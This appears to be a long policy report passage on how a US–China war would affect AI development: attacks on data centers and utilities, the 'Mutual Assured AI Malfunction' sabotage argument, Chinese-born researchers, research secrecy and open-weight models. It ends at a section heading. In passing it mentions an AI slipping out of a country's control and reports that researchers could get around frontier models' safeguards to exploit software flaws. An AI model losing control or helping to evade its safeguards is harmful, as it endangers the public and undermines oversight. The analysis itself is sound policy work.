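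Most models of a war over Taiwan still exclude missile strikes on the US mainland. Washington could not be sure whether an incoming long-range missile was nuclear, so even a conventional strike could start a nuclear war. Excluding such strikes seems reasonable for a war of weeks or months in the western Pacific. It would be less reasonable if American forces were bombing ports and air bases in mainland China, since Beijing might then want to respond in kind. Even then, Beijing would probably use its few long-range conventional missiles on military bases before data centers.

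### Electricity, water and undersea cables

Cyberattacks on utilities are more likely than missile strikes, because Chinese hackers already have access to some utilities. American officials say a group they call Volt Typhoon has broken into power and water companies so that it can disrupt a military mobilization. China denies involvement. The group stayed inside the systems of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts for over 300 days without disrupting service (Miller (2025), in *Patrick Miller Testimony*).

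Volt Typhoon was still active in early 2026. Rob Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, said that the largest electricity companies can find and remove the hackers but that many water utilities probably never will (The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*). Lee has a commercial reason to stress the danger, since Dragos sells protection against such attacks, but the US government is planning for a similar situation. In May its cybersecurity agency told operators of critical infrastructure to assume that in a conflict attackers would have some access to their systems and that outside internet and telephone links would be unreliable (Route Fifty's *CISA unveils CI Fortify to help secure critical infrastructure during conflicts* (2026)).

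A large power failure would quickly affect AI data centers. The 99 sites can draw up to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Most data centers have batteries and generators, but these are meant for short outages. Some AI sites generate their own electricity from gas, so they depend on pipelines instead. Many also need water for cooling, so the weakness of water utilities puts them at risk too.

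A temporary outage would delay AI progress only slightly. If a fifth of American AI compute lost power for 30 days, the country would lose the equivalent of six days of its total AI computing. Labs save copies of a model during training, so they could restart from a recent one. Physical damage to large power transformers would be worse, because replacements are slow to build and the war would cut off supplies from China. Investigators have mostly found Volt Typhoon's intrusions in Guam and near military bases, so the hackers may not have access to the utilities that matter most for AI.

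Cutting undersea cables would do even less to slow American research, because the labs train mainly in the United States. Customers in Asia would lose service. Researchers in London might have trouble using American clusters if the Atlantic cables were cut, but those cables are far from Taiwan.

If China stole a model's weights, the lab that made the model could still use its own copy. The theft would help China catch up if China had enough chips to run the model, so it would affect the gap between the countries more than how quickly the best models improve.

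### The argument that rivals would sabotage AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI projects could become targets even in peacetime. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

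One argument is that if only one country had superintelligence, it could dominate every other country, or lose control of the AI and endanger them all. Because either outcome would threaten its rivals, they would rather disable the project than let it succeed. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and, as a last resort, bomb data centers or threaten other assets. Since every government could expect this response, none could count on finishing first.

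Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI powers and could postpone superintelligence. If they are right, racing for dominant AI would be partly self-defeating.

The argument requires sabotage to be much easier than defense. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a giant data center would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A bunker builder interviewed in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) gave much lower figures of about twice the construction cost and a little over three years, but for far smaller buildings, so the two estimates do not really conflict. Neither kind of bunker would keep out hackers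 or disloyal employees.

One objection is that nobody knows when a rival should act. AI improves gradually, and satellites cannot detect a better algorithm, so there is no signal as clear as a nuclear attack. A government might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late. Leaders who doubt that superintelligence is close would also have no reason to risk war over it.

Sabotage might also fail to stop a project for long. A lab with copies of its models at several sites could resume work after losing one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but the worm only delayed Iran's program. A rival would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk discovery and retaliation.

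Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make the standoff safer by agreeing on what each level of attack means, allowing inspections, and sparing data centers that serve only ordinary customers. These measures are sensible in peacetime, but most would fail once the United States and China were fighting.

War would also remove the risk of starting one, which is among the main reasons not to launch a cyberattack on an AI site. A site could become a target because of its military use, even if no one there was working on superintelligence. Maven, the American military's targeting system, runs on Amazon's cloud. RUSI's analysts explain that a data center with both military and civilian users can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the civilian harm, although an attacker can rarely tell what is running inside. Iran gave a similar reason for its strikes on data centers.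 Those strikes show that war can make data centers targets, but they are not evidence for MAIM, because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building a dominant AI.

In a war of a few months, China would have little reason to attack a training run that would finish after the fighting. It would have more reason in a long war, especially if the US government put the country's chips into one national program. Pooling the chips could produce a stronger model sooner, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a project would be easy to see from space and vulnerable to a preemptive attack. Spreading the work across many sites would reduce that danger but make training harder.

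### Which labs would survive as companies?

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab would almost certainly survive, because both belong to companies that earn large profits from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips, are more exposed to a loss of funding. Anthropic uses a data center owned by a rival, SpaceXAI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

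Bankruptcy would not necessarily close a lab, because American law lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. But with chips so scarce, the owners of the data centers it rents could easily find other tenants. Its researchers might also leave, because much of their pay is in shares that bankruptcy would probably make worthless. A lab without a buyer could lose most of its best people within months.

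A sale to one of the large cloud companies would give the researchers chips and a secure employer. There is some evidence that a team would move together. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated Altman within days, so the move never happened. Regulators might object to such a sale in peacetime but would be less likely to block a rescue during a war.

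Full nationalization would be harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act no longer gives that authority, but Congress could pass a new law. The government ran the railroads from the end of 1917 to 1920 and mostly kept their staff. But AI researchers have many more employers to choose from, and few would accept ordinary federal salaries. To keep them, the government would do better to leave the lab private, pay for its work through contracts and perhaps buy a stake, as it did with Intel.

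Moving a lab abroad would achieve little, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Moving its staff within the country would be fairly easy, since researchers in San Francisco already use clusters thousands of kilometers away.

A sale to a cloud company would probably keep the most researchers together, followed by government funding for a lab that stayed private. A forced merger of rival labs would risk losing more of them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with how it was run, and some of their staff might resign rather than work for it again.

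## Chinese-born researchers in American labs

Many researchers at American AI labs come from China. During a war, the US government could bar them from sensitive work or detain them, and the Chinese government could press them to return home or pass on secrets. The loss to the labs would depend on how many of these researchers they employ and on the researchers' legal status.

### How many there are

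The best counts cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and use the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, published in 2023 by the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, found that people from the United States and China made up 75 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, up from 58 percent in 2019. The Chinese share rose from 27 to 38 percent, just above the American share, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*.

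Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, continues the series with over 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. The Chinese share of researchers working in the United States rose another four points, which puts it at about 42 percent. It rose even though 69 percent of researchers with Chinese first degrees now work in China, up from 57 percent in 2022.

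These figures cover American AI research in general. Conference authors include many professors and students, and the leading labs publish little of their best work. The method also counts as American someone who left China at 15 and went to college in California. No frontier lab publishes its own figure. The New York Times reported that seven of the first 11 researchers Meta named for its superintelligence lab in 2025 were born in China, but 11 star recruits are a poor guide to a whole company. A reasonable guess is that 25 to 40 percent of research staff at the leading labs were born in China.

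Most of those who came have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. American institutions thus lost a little over 2 percent of the group a year, during a trade war, a pandemic and criminal investigations.

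### What American law allows

The law treats these researchers differently depending on whether they have become permanent residents or citizens.

| | Chinese citizen on a temporary visa | Permanent resident | Naturalized American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to stay | Government can revoke the visa | Government needs legal grounds for removal | Secure unless a court cancels the citizenship |
| Work with export-controlled technology | Employer needs a license | No license needed | No license needed |
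| Security clearance | Normally ineligible | Normally ineligible | Eligible, but relatives in China can count against them |
| Alien Enemies Act | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the labs' Chinese-born staff by these groups. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) found that about half of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent had entered American academia after 2018. Chinese applicants often wait years for permanent residence, then usually another five years before they can apply for citizenship, so many recent arrivals are probably still Chinese citizens.

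Visa holders would be the easiest to exclude. The president can suspend the entry of whole classes of foreigners, and courts rarely review visa decisions. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has already made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers.

Export rules could also push visa holders out of frontier work without removing them from the country. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Published research is exempt. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. A wartime government could restore the rule and extend it to training methods, which would force labs to get licenses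 for Chinese visa holders or move them to other work.

#### The Alien Enemies Act

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president detain or remove natives or citizens of a hostile country who are 14 or older and have not become American citizens. It applies when Congress has declared war, or when a foreign government carries out or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" against American territory. The president must also issue a public proclamation. Because the act covers natives as well as citizens, someone born in China who later became Canadian could be an enemy alien, even though export rules would treat the same person as Canadian.

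Before 2025, presidents had used the Alien Enemies Act only in three declared wars, the War of 1812 and the two World Wars, according to WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members*. In March 2025 President Trump invoked it against a Venezuelan gang. The Supreme Court did not decide whether this was lawful, but it required the government to give detainees notice and time to challenge their removal in court. In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the gang's activities did not amount to an invasion or incursion (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025, *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*).

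The full court set that ruling aside, then dismissed the appeal in August 2026 because the government had removed the three plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law. Vladeck points out in *The End of the Alien Enemies* that this leaves no binding decision on what the act's conditions mean. He also reports that the government appears to have removed nobody under the act since March 15, 2025.

These rulings would give Chinese researchers little protection in a war with China. If Congress declared war, the main objection in the Venezuelan case would disappear. Without a declaration, a Chinese missile strike on Guam would support a claim of "incursion" far better than drug trafficking did. Fighting confined to Taiwan and the sea around it would be harder to call an incursion. Detainees could still go to court, but in 1948 the Supreme Court held that judges could not second-guess the president's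 decision to remove an enemy alien, and that the power lasted until the war had formally ended.

A government with the power to detain people may use it on only some of them. Roughly a million citizens of Germany, Italy and Japan lived in the United States during the Second World War, and the government interned about 31,000 enemy aliens and their relatives. Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942 while he led the work on the first nuclear reactor. A government that wanted better AI could make similar exceptions. But American citizenship did not always protect people. The army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes, and most were American citizens. The Supreme Court upheld that policy in 1944 and repudiated its decision in 2018.

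### Pressure from Beijing

China has increasingly restricted foreign travel by AI researchers who work there. DeepSeek staff began surrendering their passports in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By May 2026, top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba, needed approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Since September 15, the government can also stop citizens from leaving over some violations of export-control and technology rules (Zhou, *China's new exit and entry regulation*, 2026). Later that month, Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, cited a Bloomberg report that some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for their spouses and children to take short trips abroad.

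These rules target people who work in China, but a researcher from an American lab who visited family there could also have trouble leaving. In a war, Beijing might order its citizens home. It would have the most influence over students on government scholarships, who already agree to return and work in China for a time. It could not enforce a recall inside the United States, but it could threaten relatives. For three years from 2018, China stopped two American siblings from leaving, apparently to make their father, a fugitive banker, return.

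### The case for restrictions

Theft of AI secrets is a real danger. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. To avoid detection, he pasted material into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

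War would increase the security risk because Beijing would have more reason to coerce Chinese-born researchers. Background checks can find debts and undisclosed jobs, but a loyal employee may become a risk only when Chinese officials pressure a parent in Shanghai. One person could do great damage by copying a model's weights.

This is a good argument for limiting who can copy weights and key code, but a weaker one for excluding everyone born in China. If one in a thousand Chinese-born employees would steal under pressure, a lab that excluded them all would lose 999 honest researchers for each thief it stopped. Access limits also work against thieves of other nationalities. But they take time to install, and a government that learned of a serious theft in the first week of a war might not wait for them.

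### What suspicion did to research

The best evidence on how researchers respond comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the campaign openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen, mostly for failing to disclose Chinese ties. In one prominent case, prosecutors dropped all charges against the MIT engineer Gang Chen a year after his arrest, but his research group had already dispersed. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) argues that the campaign found too little illegal activity to justify the harm it did.

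Xie and colleagues used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to track scientists who moved back to China. By 2018, junior scientists in engineering and computer science were returning at four to five times the 2005–2010 rate, and by 2021 at five to six times. Departures were therefore rising well before the campaign and then rose somewhat faster. At least 1,400 scientists moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2021 (Lo, *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*), still a very small part of the total.

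Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 university researchers of Chinese origin, and 61 percent had considered leaving the United States. That figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, because worried people were more likely to answer. Thirteen of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers left, which suggests that few people with good jobs act on such thoughts.

Suspicion may do more harm to the work of those who stay. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compares ethnically Chinese scientists with similar peers before and after US–China relations worsened in 2016. Those in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive and 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to start American doctorates, and many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The declines began before the China Initiative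 and affected people with no professional ties to China, so Flynn and colleagues blame perceived hostility more than any particular policy.

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied 113,000 scientists in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* and found that output also fell among those who had worked with partners in China, compared with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere.

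Both studies cover science in general. Company labs may differ because they do not depend on federal grants, which many of the surveyed scientists had become afraid to apply for. Flynn and colleagues cite a study in which skilled Chinese immigrants at American companies worked harder as tensions rose, perhaps to protect their jobs. But a war would be far more frightening than anything these researchers experienced after 2016.

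### How much American labs might lose

Suppose 40 percent of a lab's research staff come from China. At a guess, 30 percent of them hold temporary visas, 30 percent are permanent residents and 40 percent are American citizens.

Under a mild policy, the government stops issuing new visas and restricts access to secrets. Within a year, a tenth of the visa holders and 3 percent of the others leave, and the rest become 10 percent less productive, as in Flynn and colleagues' study. Under a harsh policy, the government bars all noncitizens, a tenth of the Chinese-born citizens resign, and the remaining citizens also become 10 percent less productive.

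| | Staff lost | Research work lost | Research work lost if 25 percent of staff come from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild policy | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Harsh policy | 26% | 27% | 17% |

Most of the loss under the mild policy comes from people who stay, while nearly all of the loss under the harsh policy comes from excluding researchers. The result under the harsh policy depends heavily on how many researchers have become citizens.

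As with engineers moved to military projects, progress would fall by less than research work. If a lab loses a fraction x of its research work, and progress depends on that work with an exponent a, progress falls by

1 − (1 − x)ᵃ

If a is between 0.3 and 0.7, a plausible but uncertain range, the mild policy slows progress by 2 to 4 percent and the harsh one by 9 to 20 percent. If a chip cutoff left a lab with nine to twelve months of normal progress in two years, the harsh policy would remove at most two and a half of those months, much less than the chip shortage would.

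The first months would be the hardest because nobody would have time to hand over work. AI systems that can do more of the research would reduce the loss. In a war lasting years, the lack of new students from China would matter more each year.

### What China could do with those who returned

Qian Xuesen's case is the usual warning against driving researchers out. Qian was a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist ties, which he denied, and briefly jailed him when he tried to leave for China. It then kept him under close watch until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and let him go while negotiating for the release of American prisoners. He went on to lead China's missile program.

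Qian's work took years to produce results, even with help. China's first missile, launched in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet design, and the country did not test a missile with a nuclear warhead until 1966. The Chinese government also gave Qian whatever scarce materials it could find. AI researchers returning during a war would need chips, which China would have trouble supplying.

China already has far more researchers than its chips can support. It employs 41 percent of the authors in the Carnegie Endowment's count, and the United States employs 34 percent. But the United States has about seven times as much AI compute, or nearly nine times as much per author. China also trains frontier researchers who have never studied or worked abroad, according to a Hoover Institution and Stanford study described in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026).

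If the Carnegie Endowment's shares hold for all 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference, about 3,700 of them are from China and work in the United States, and about 10,500 work in China. If 60 percent of the first group are not American citizens and all of those noncitizens moved to China, China's pool of researchers would grow by about a fifth. Its progress would increase by much less than a fifth if the larger pool had to share the same number of chips.

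A few returnees could matter far more than the average one. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who moved to China, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight models. Someone from a frontier lab would also know which expensive experiments had failed, which is most useful to a developer that cannot afford to repeat them. This knowledge would lose value within a year or two as methods changed.

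Even harsh American policy might not send many researchers to China. Detained researchers would work for neither country, and few flights would be running. Others would probably prefer Canada, Britain or Singapore, where American companies could still employ some of them.

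## Secrecy, and the end of open publication and open weights

Fear of spying could lead American labs to lose some of their Chinese-born researchers, and it would also limit what everyone else could publish. Stopping the release of papers, open code and open-weight models would help protect an American lead, but American labs also learn from these releases.

### Legal tools for keeping AI research secret

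The US government can classify research that it funds or controls. An official must decide that particular information needs protection, and then only people with security clearances may see it. A lab that pays for its own research is outside this system unless it takes on secret government work.

Patent secrecy orders apply to private inventions too. If the head of an agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and keep the application unpublished (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies have to renew an order every year in peacetime, but not during a declared war or national emergency. The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,792 orders in effect in 2018. Secrecy orders would hide little frontier AI, because labs mostly keep their training methods as trade secrets and can avoid an order by not applying for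 a patent.

Export rules are a more powerful tool. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned its January rule on model weights, saying it "would have stifled American innovation," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A year later the department went further than that rule, telling Anthropic on June 12, 2026, that it needed a license to give any foreigner anywhere access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

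The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the order unprecedented. Commerce had long advised companies that using software over the internet does not count as an export. A customer sued to overturn the order, and a court might well have found it unlawful. But the order, a single letter, took two leading models offline for 18 days in peacetime, and a wartime government could send similar letters to many companies before any court ruled.

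Export rules exempt published research, so the government would have to act before a lab released a paper or a model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

#### Could AI research be "born secret"?

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if no official has classified it. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that the rule applies even if the government neither owns nor controls the information. In 1979 a judge used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had based on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

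Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the act may already apply to some AI models. If users could extract bomb designs from an open-weight model, its weights might be secret. If a closed model had good filters, only the forbidden answers might be secret. The act does not cover new training methods, so Congress would have to pass another law to make AI research secret in the same way.

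Such a law would be hard to write. The first draft of the 1946 act left basic nuclear science unrestricted and controlled only the related technology, but Congress could not find a clear line between the two and controlled nearly everything. The line would be even harder to draw in AI, because banks, hospitals and phone makers use many of the same methods as frontier labs. A law limited to the largest training runs seems more likely.

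### The physicists who censored themselves in 1940

Researchers may also choose secrecy before any law requires it. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold papers that could help Germany build a bomb. They failed to agree in 1939, but in 1940 American physicists began holding back important results. In June of that year, the physicist Gregory Breit organized a committee to review fission papers before publication. Sensitive papers went to a few researchers, and journals would eventually print them with their original dates so that the authors kept the credit.

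One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This is good evidence that secrecy can slow a follower, although secrecy worked so well here only because the Germans made a mistake. An AI embargo would also have to cover tens of thousands of researchers.

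### Who would lose most from a publication ban?

The leading labs would give up little by publishing nothing, because they already disclose little about their best models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored developers on their openness, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about training data and compute. Some of the fall may reflect new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

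The number of papers has changed less. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded less than 2 percent of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11 percent in 2020, and that the share has since fallen by about a seventh. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) also finds a decline at five AI conferences, and suggests that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic work. So companies can still publish at conferences while hiding the methods that matter most to them.

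Universities would suffer first. Academic careers depend on publishing, and few students could get security clearances, least of all the many from abroad. Small companies that adapt open models would lose both the models and the papers explaining how to improve them. The frontier labs would suffer more gradually, as fewer ideas reached them from outside and security rules made it harder for engineers to talk to people at rival labs or change jobs.

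### How fast methods spread now

Commercial secrecy has not stopped rivals from catching up quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining its training in detail. Four months later DeepSeek released a capable one with open weights. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot train on their questions.

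These gaps are only a rough measure of how long an idea takes to spread. Open-weight developers usually have fewer chips, which widens the gap, but some of them train on the outputs of American models, which narrows it. The gaps also reflect peacetime conditions, in which engineers change companies, companies study rivals' models as customers, and Chinese and American researchers meet at conferences. War would cut off many of these exchanges, so ideas would probably take longer to reach the other country.

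### What secrecy orders did to invention in the Second World War

The best evidence on forced secrecy comes from World War II patents. The US patent office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, on about one in 25 applications, and in November 1945 it lifted nearly all of those still in force. An invention from 1940 could therefore have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to study the effects of secrecy.

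Later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had been secret for longer. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which summarizes an earlier draft, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940. Gross found no such pattern among applications that officials had considered but left public, so secrecy was probably the cause. Companies that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960.

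Large companies and those doing government war research suffered less from secrecy orders. If AI followed the same pattern, frontier labs with military contracts would adapt fairly well, and small developers without such contracts would do worst. But a secrecy order also took away the inventor's patent rights and often the chance to sell the product. AI labs rely much less on patents, so secrecy would harm them mainly by cutting off their access to other people's work.

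The orders did keep the technology hidden. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in print only after the orders ended.

### The likely end of Chinese open-weight releases

Meta's Llama series used to be the best-known open models, but by February 2026 the best-known ones all came from China, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models were already common across the American economy and that no American open-weight model could compete on price and performance. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. Which open models Western researchers and start-ups can download therefore depends heavily on decisions in Beijing.

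China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. They would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through a Chinese app or website, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get simplified licenses, and technology that was already public would be exempt. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to keep releasing models openly. But officials had also discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

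War would probably lead Beijing to restrict open models, because the American military could use them too. Beijing might still release weaker models to win users in neutral countries or take customers from American labs.

Washington could also ban Chinese models. The Commerce Department has examined putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would effectively block American access to their technology without a license, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that it had not done so by mid-October. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November officials were considering a milder rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly to avoid angering Beijing. In a war, Washington would no longer have that reason to prefer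 the milder rule.

Already downloaded copies of open-weight models would keep working, but they would fall further behind the frontier every month. University researchers who need to look inside a model would have to study old ones. American labs would also lose the methods that Chinese developers publish alongside their models, such as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning technique, GRPO. The House committee wants an American alternative, but a wartime government might hesitate to release one that China could download.

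### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which both companies plan to adopt in the first half of 2027.

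Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack threatened a system in use. Willison (2026) quoted a commenter who welcomed such work because the world was in the middle of choosing new cryptography. Publishing an attack helps cryptographers reject a bad candidate, but it helps criminals if the target is already in use.

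Secrecy also left the public unsure how worried to be. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the labs and officials then coordinated their statements to calm fears. Outside experts could not settle the question because they could not see the work.

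Like the physicists of 1940, the labs seem to have restricted their results voluntarily. But two competitors made such discoveries separately within months, which suggests a capable lab in another country could too. The labs cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses.

### Would secrecy slow the leader or the follower?

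Secrecy could slow both countries because labs would repeat one another's work, including failed experiments. That waste would matter more in a war, when chips were scarce and better methods were the main source of progress. Secrecy would probably slow the country that is behind more, since a follower usually has more to learn from a leader than the reverse. A national team with security clearances could, however, share methods that American labs now hide from one another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement with allies, in which the partners would carry out frontier training runs together at secure sites.

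The balance depends largely on whether the labs really do share. As an invented example, suppose that five American labs, American universities and Chinese developers each find 30 percent of the year's useful ideas, independently of one another. The universities and Chinese developers publish everything, and half of each American lab's discoveries leak to everyone. The share of ideas that a group ends up with is

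1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)…

where each x is the share it gets from one source, including its own work.

| | Each American lab | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Current openness | 82% | 78% |
| Complete secrecy, American labs separate | 30% | 30% |
| Complete secrecy, American labs pooled | 83% | 30% |

In this example, pooling makes up for the outside ideas that American labs lose, while Chinese developers fall far behind. Adding cleared university researchers to the pool would raise the American figure to 88 percent. The real differences would be smaller, because labs often pursue the same promising ideas and spies would carry some of them to China. But secrecy without pooling would leave American labs worse off than they are now.

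Pooling would be difficult because security officials usually want to divide a secret project into parts. Manhattan Project workers could learn only what their jobs required. Quist reports that this rule significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost caused an accidental chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. An AI program with the same rule would lose much of the benefit of bringing the labs together.

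## Whether Chinese frontier AI could advance under blockade

Wartime secrecy would stop Chinese labs from learning many of the methods they now get from American ones. An American embargo, perhaps backed by a naval blockade of China, would also cut off foreign chips, spare parts and fuel. The labs could keep using the chips they had, so their progress would depend largely on how many more China could make itself.

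### How far Chinese models trail

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from almost nothing to about a year. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). The gap looks larger when measured in time. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on its capabilities index, with a range of four to 14 months.

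The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examined Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July. American models had reached K3's level less than two months earlier on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that gives most weight to agents and short coding tasks, and four to five months earlier on Epoch AI's broader index.

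Both figures describe the past. scaling01 also used the trends of Moonshot and its rival Z.AI to estimate that Chinese labs would take almost nine months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, which is 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

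Six months is a reasonable starting estimate of the gap in general ability between Chinese and American models. The gap is much wider in hacking, which could matter a great deal in a war. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

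### Where Chinese labs get their compute

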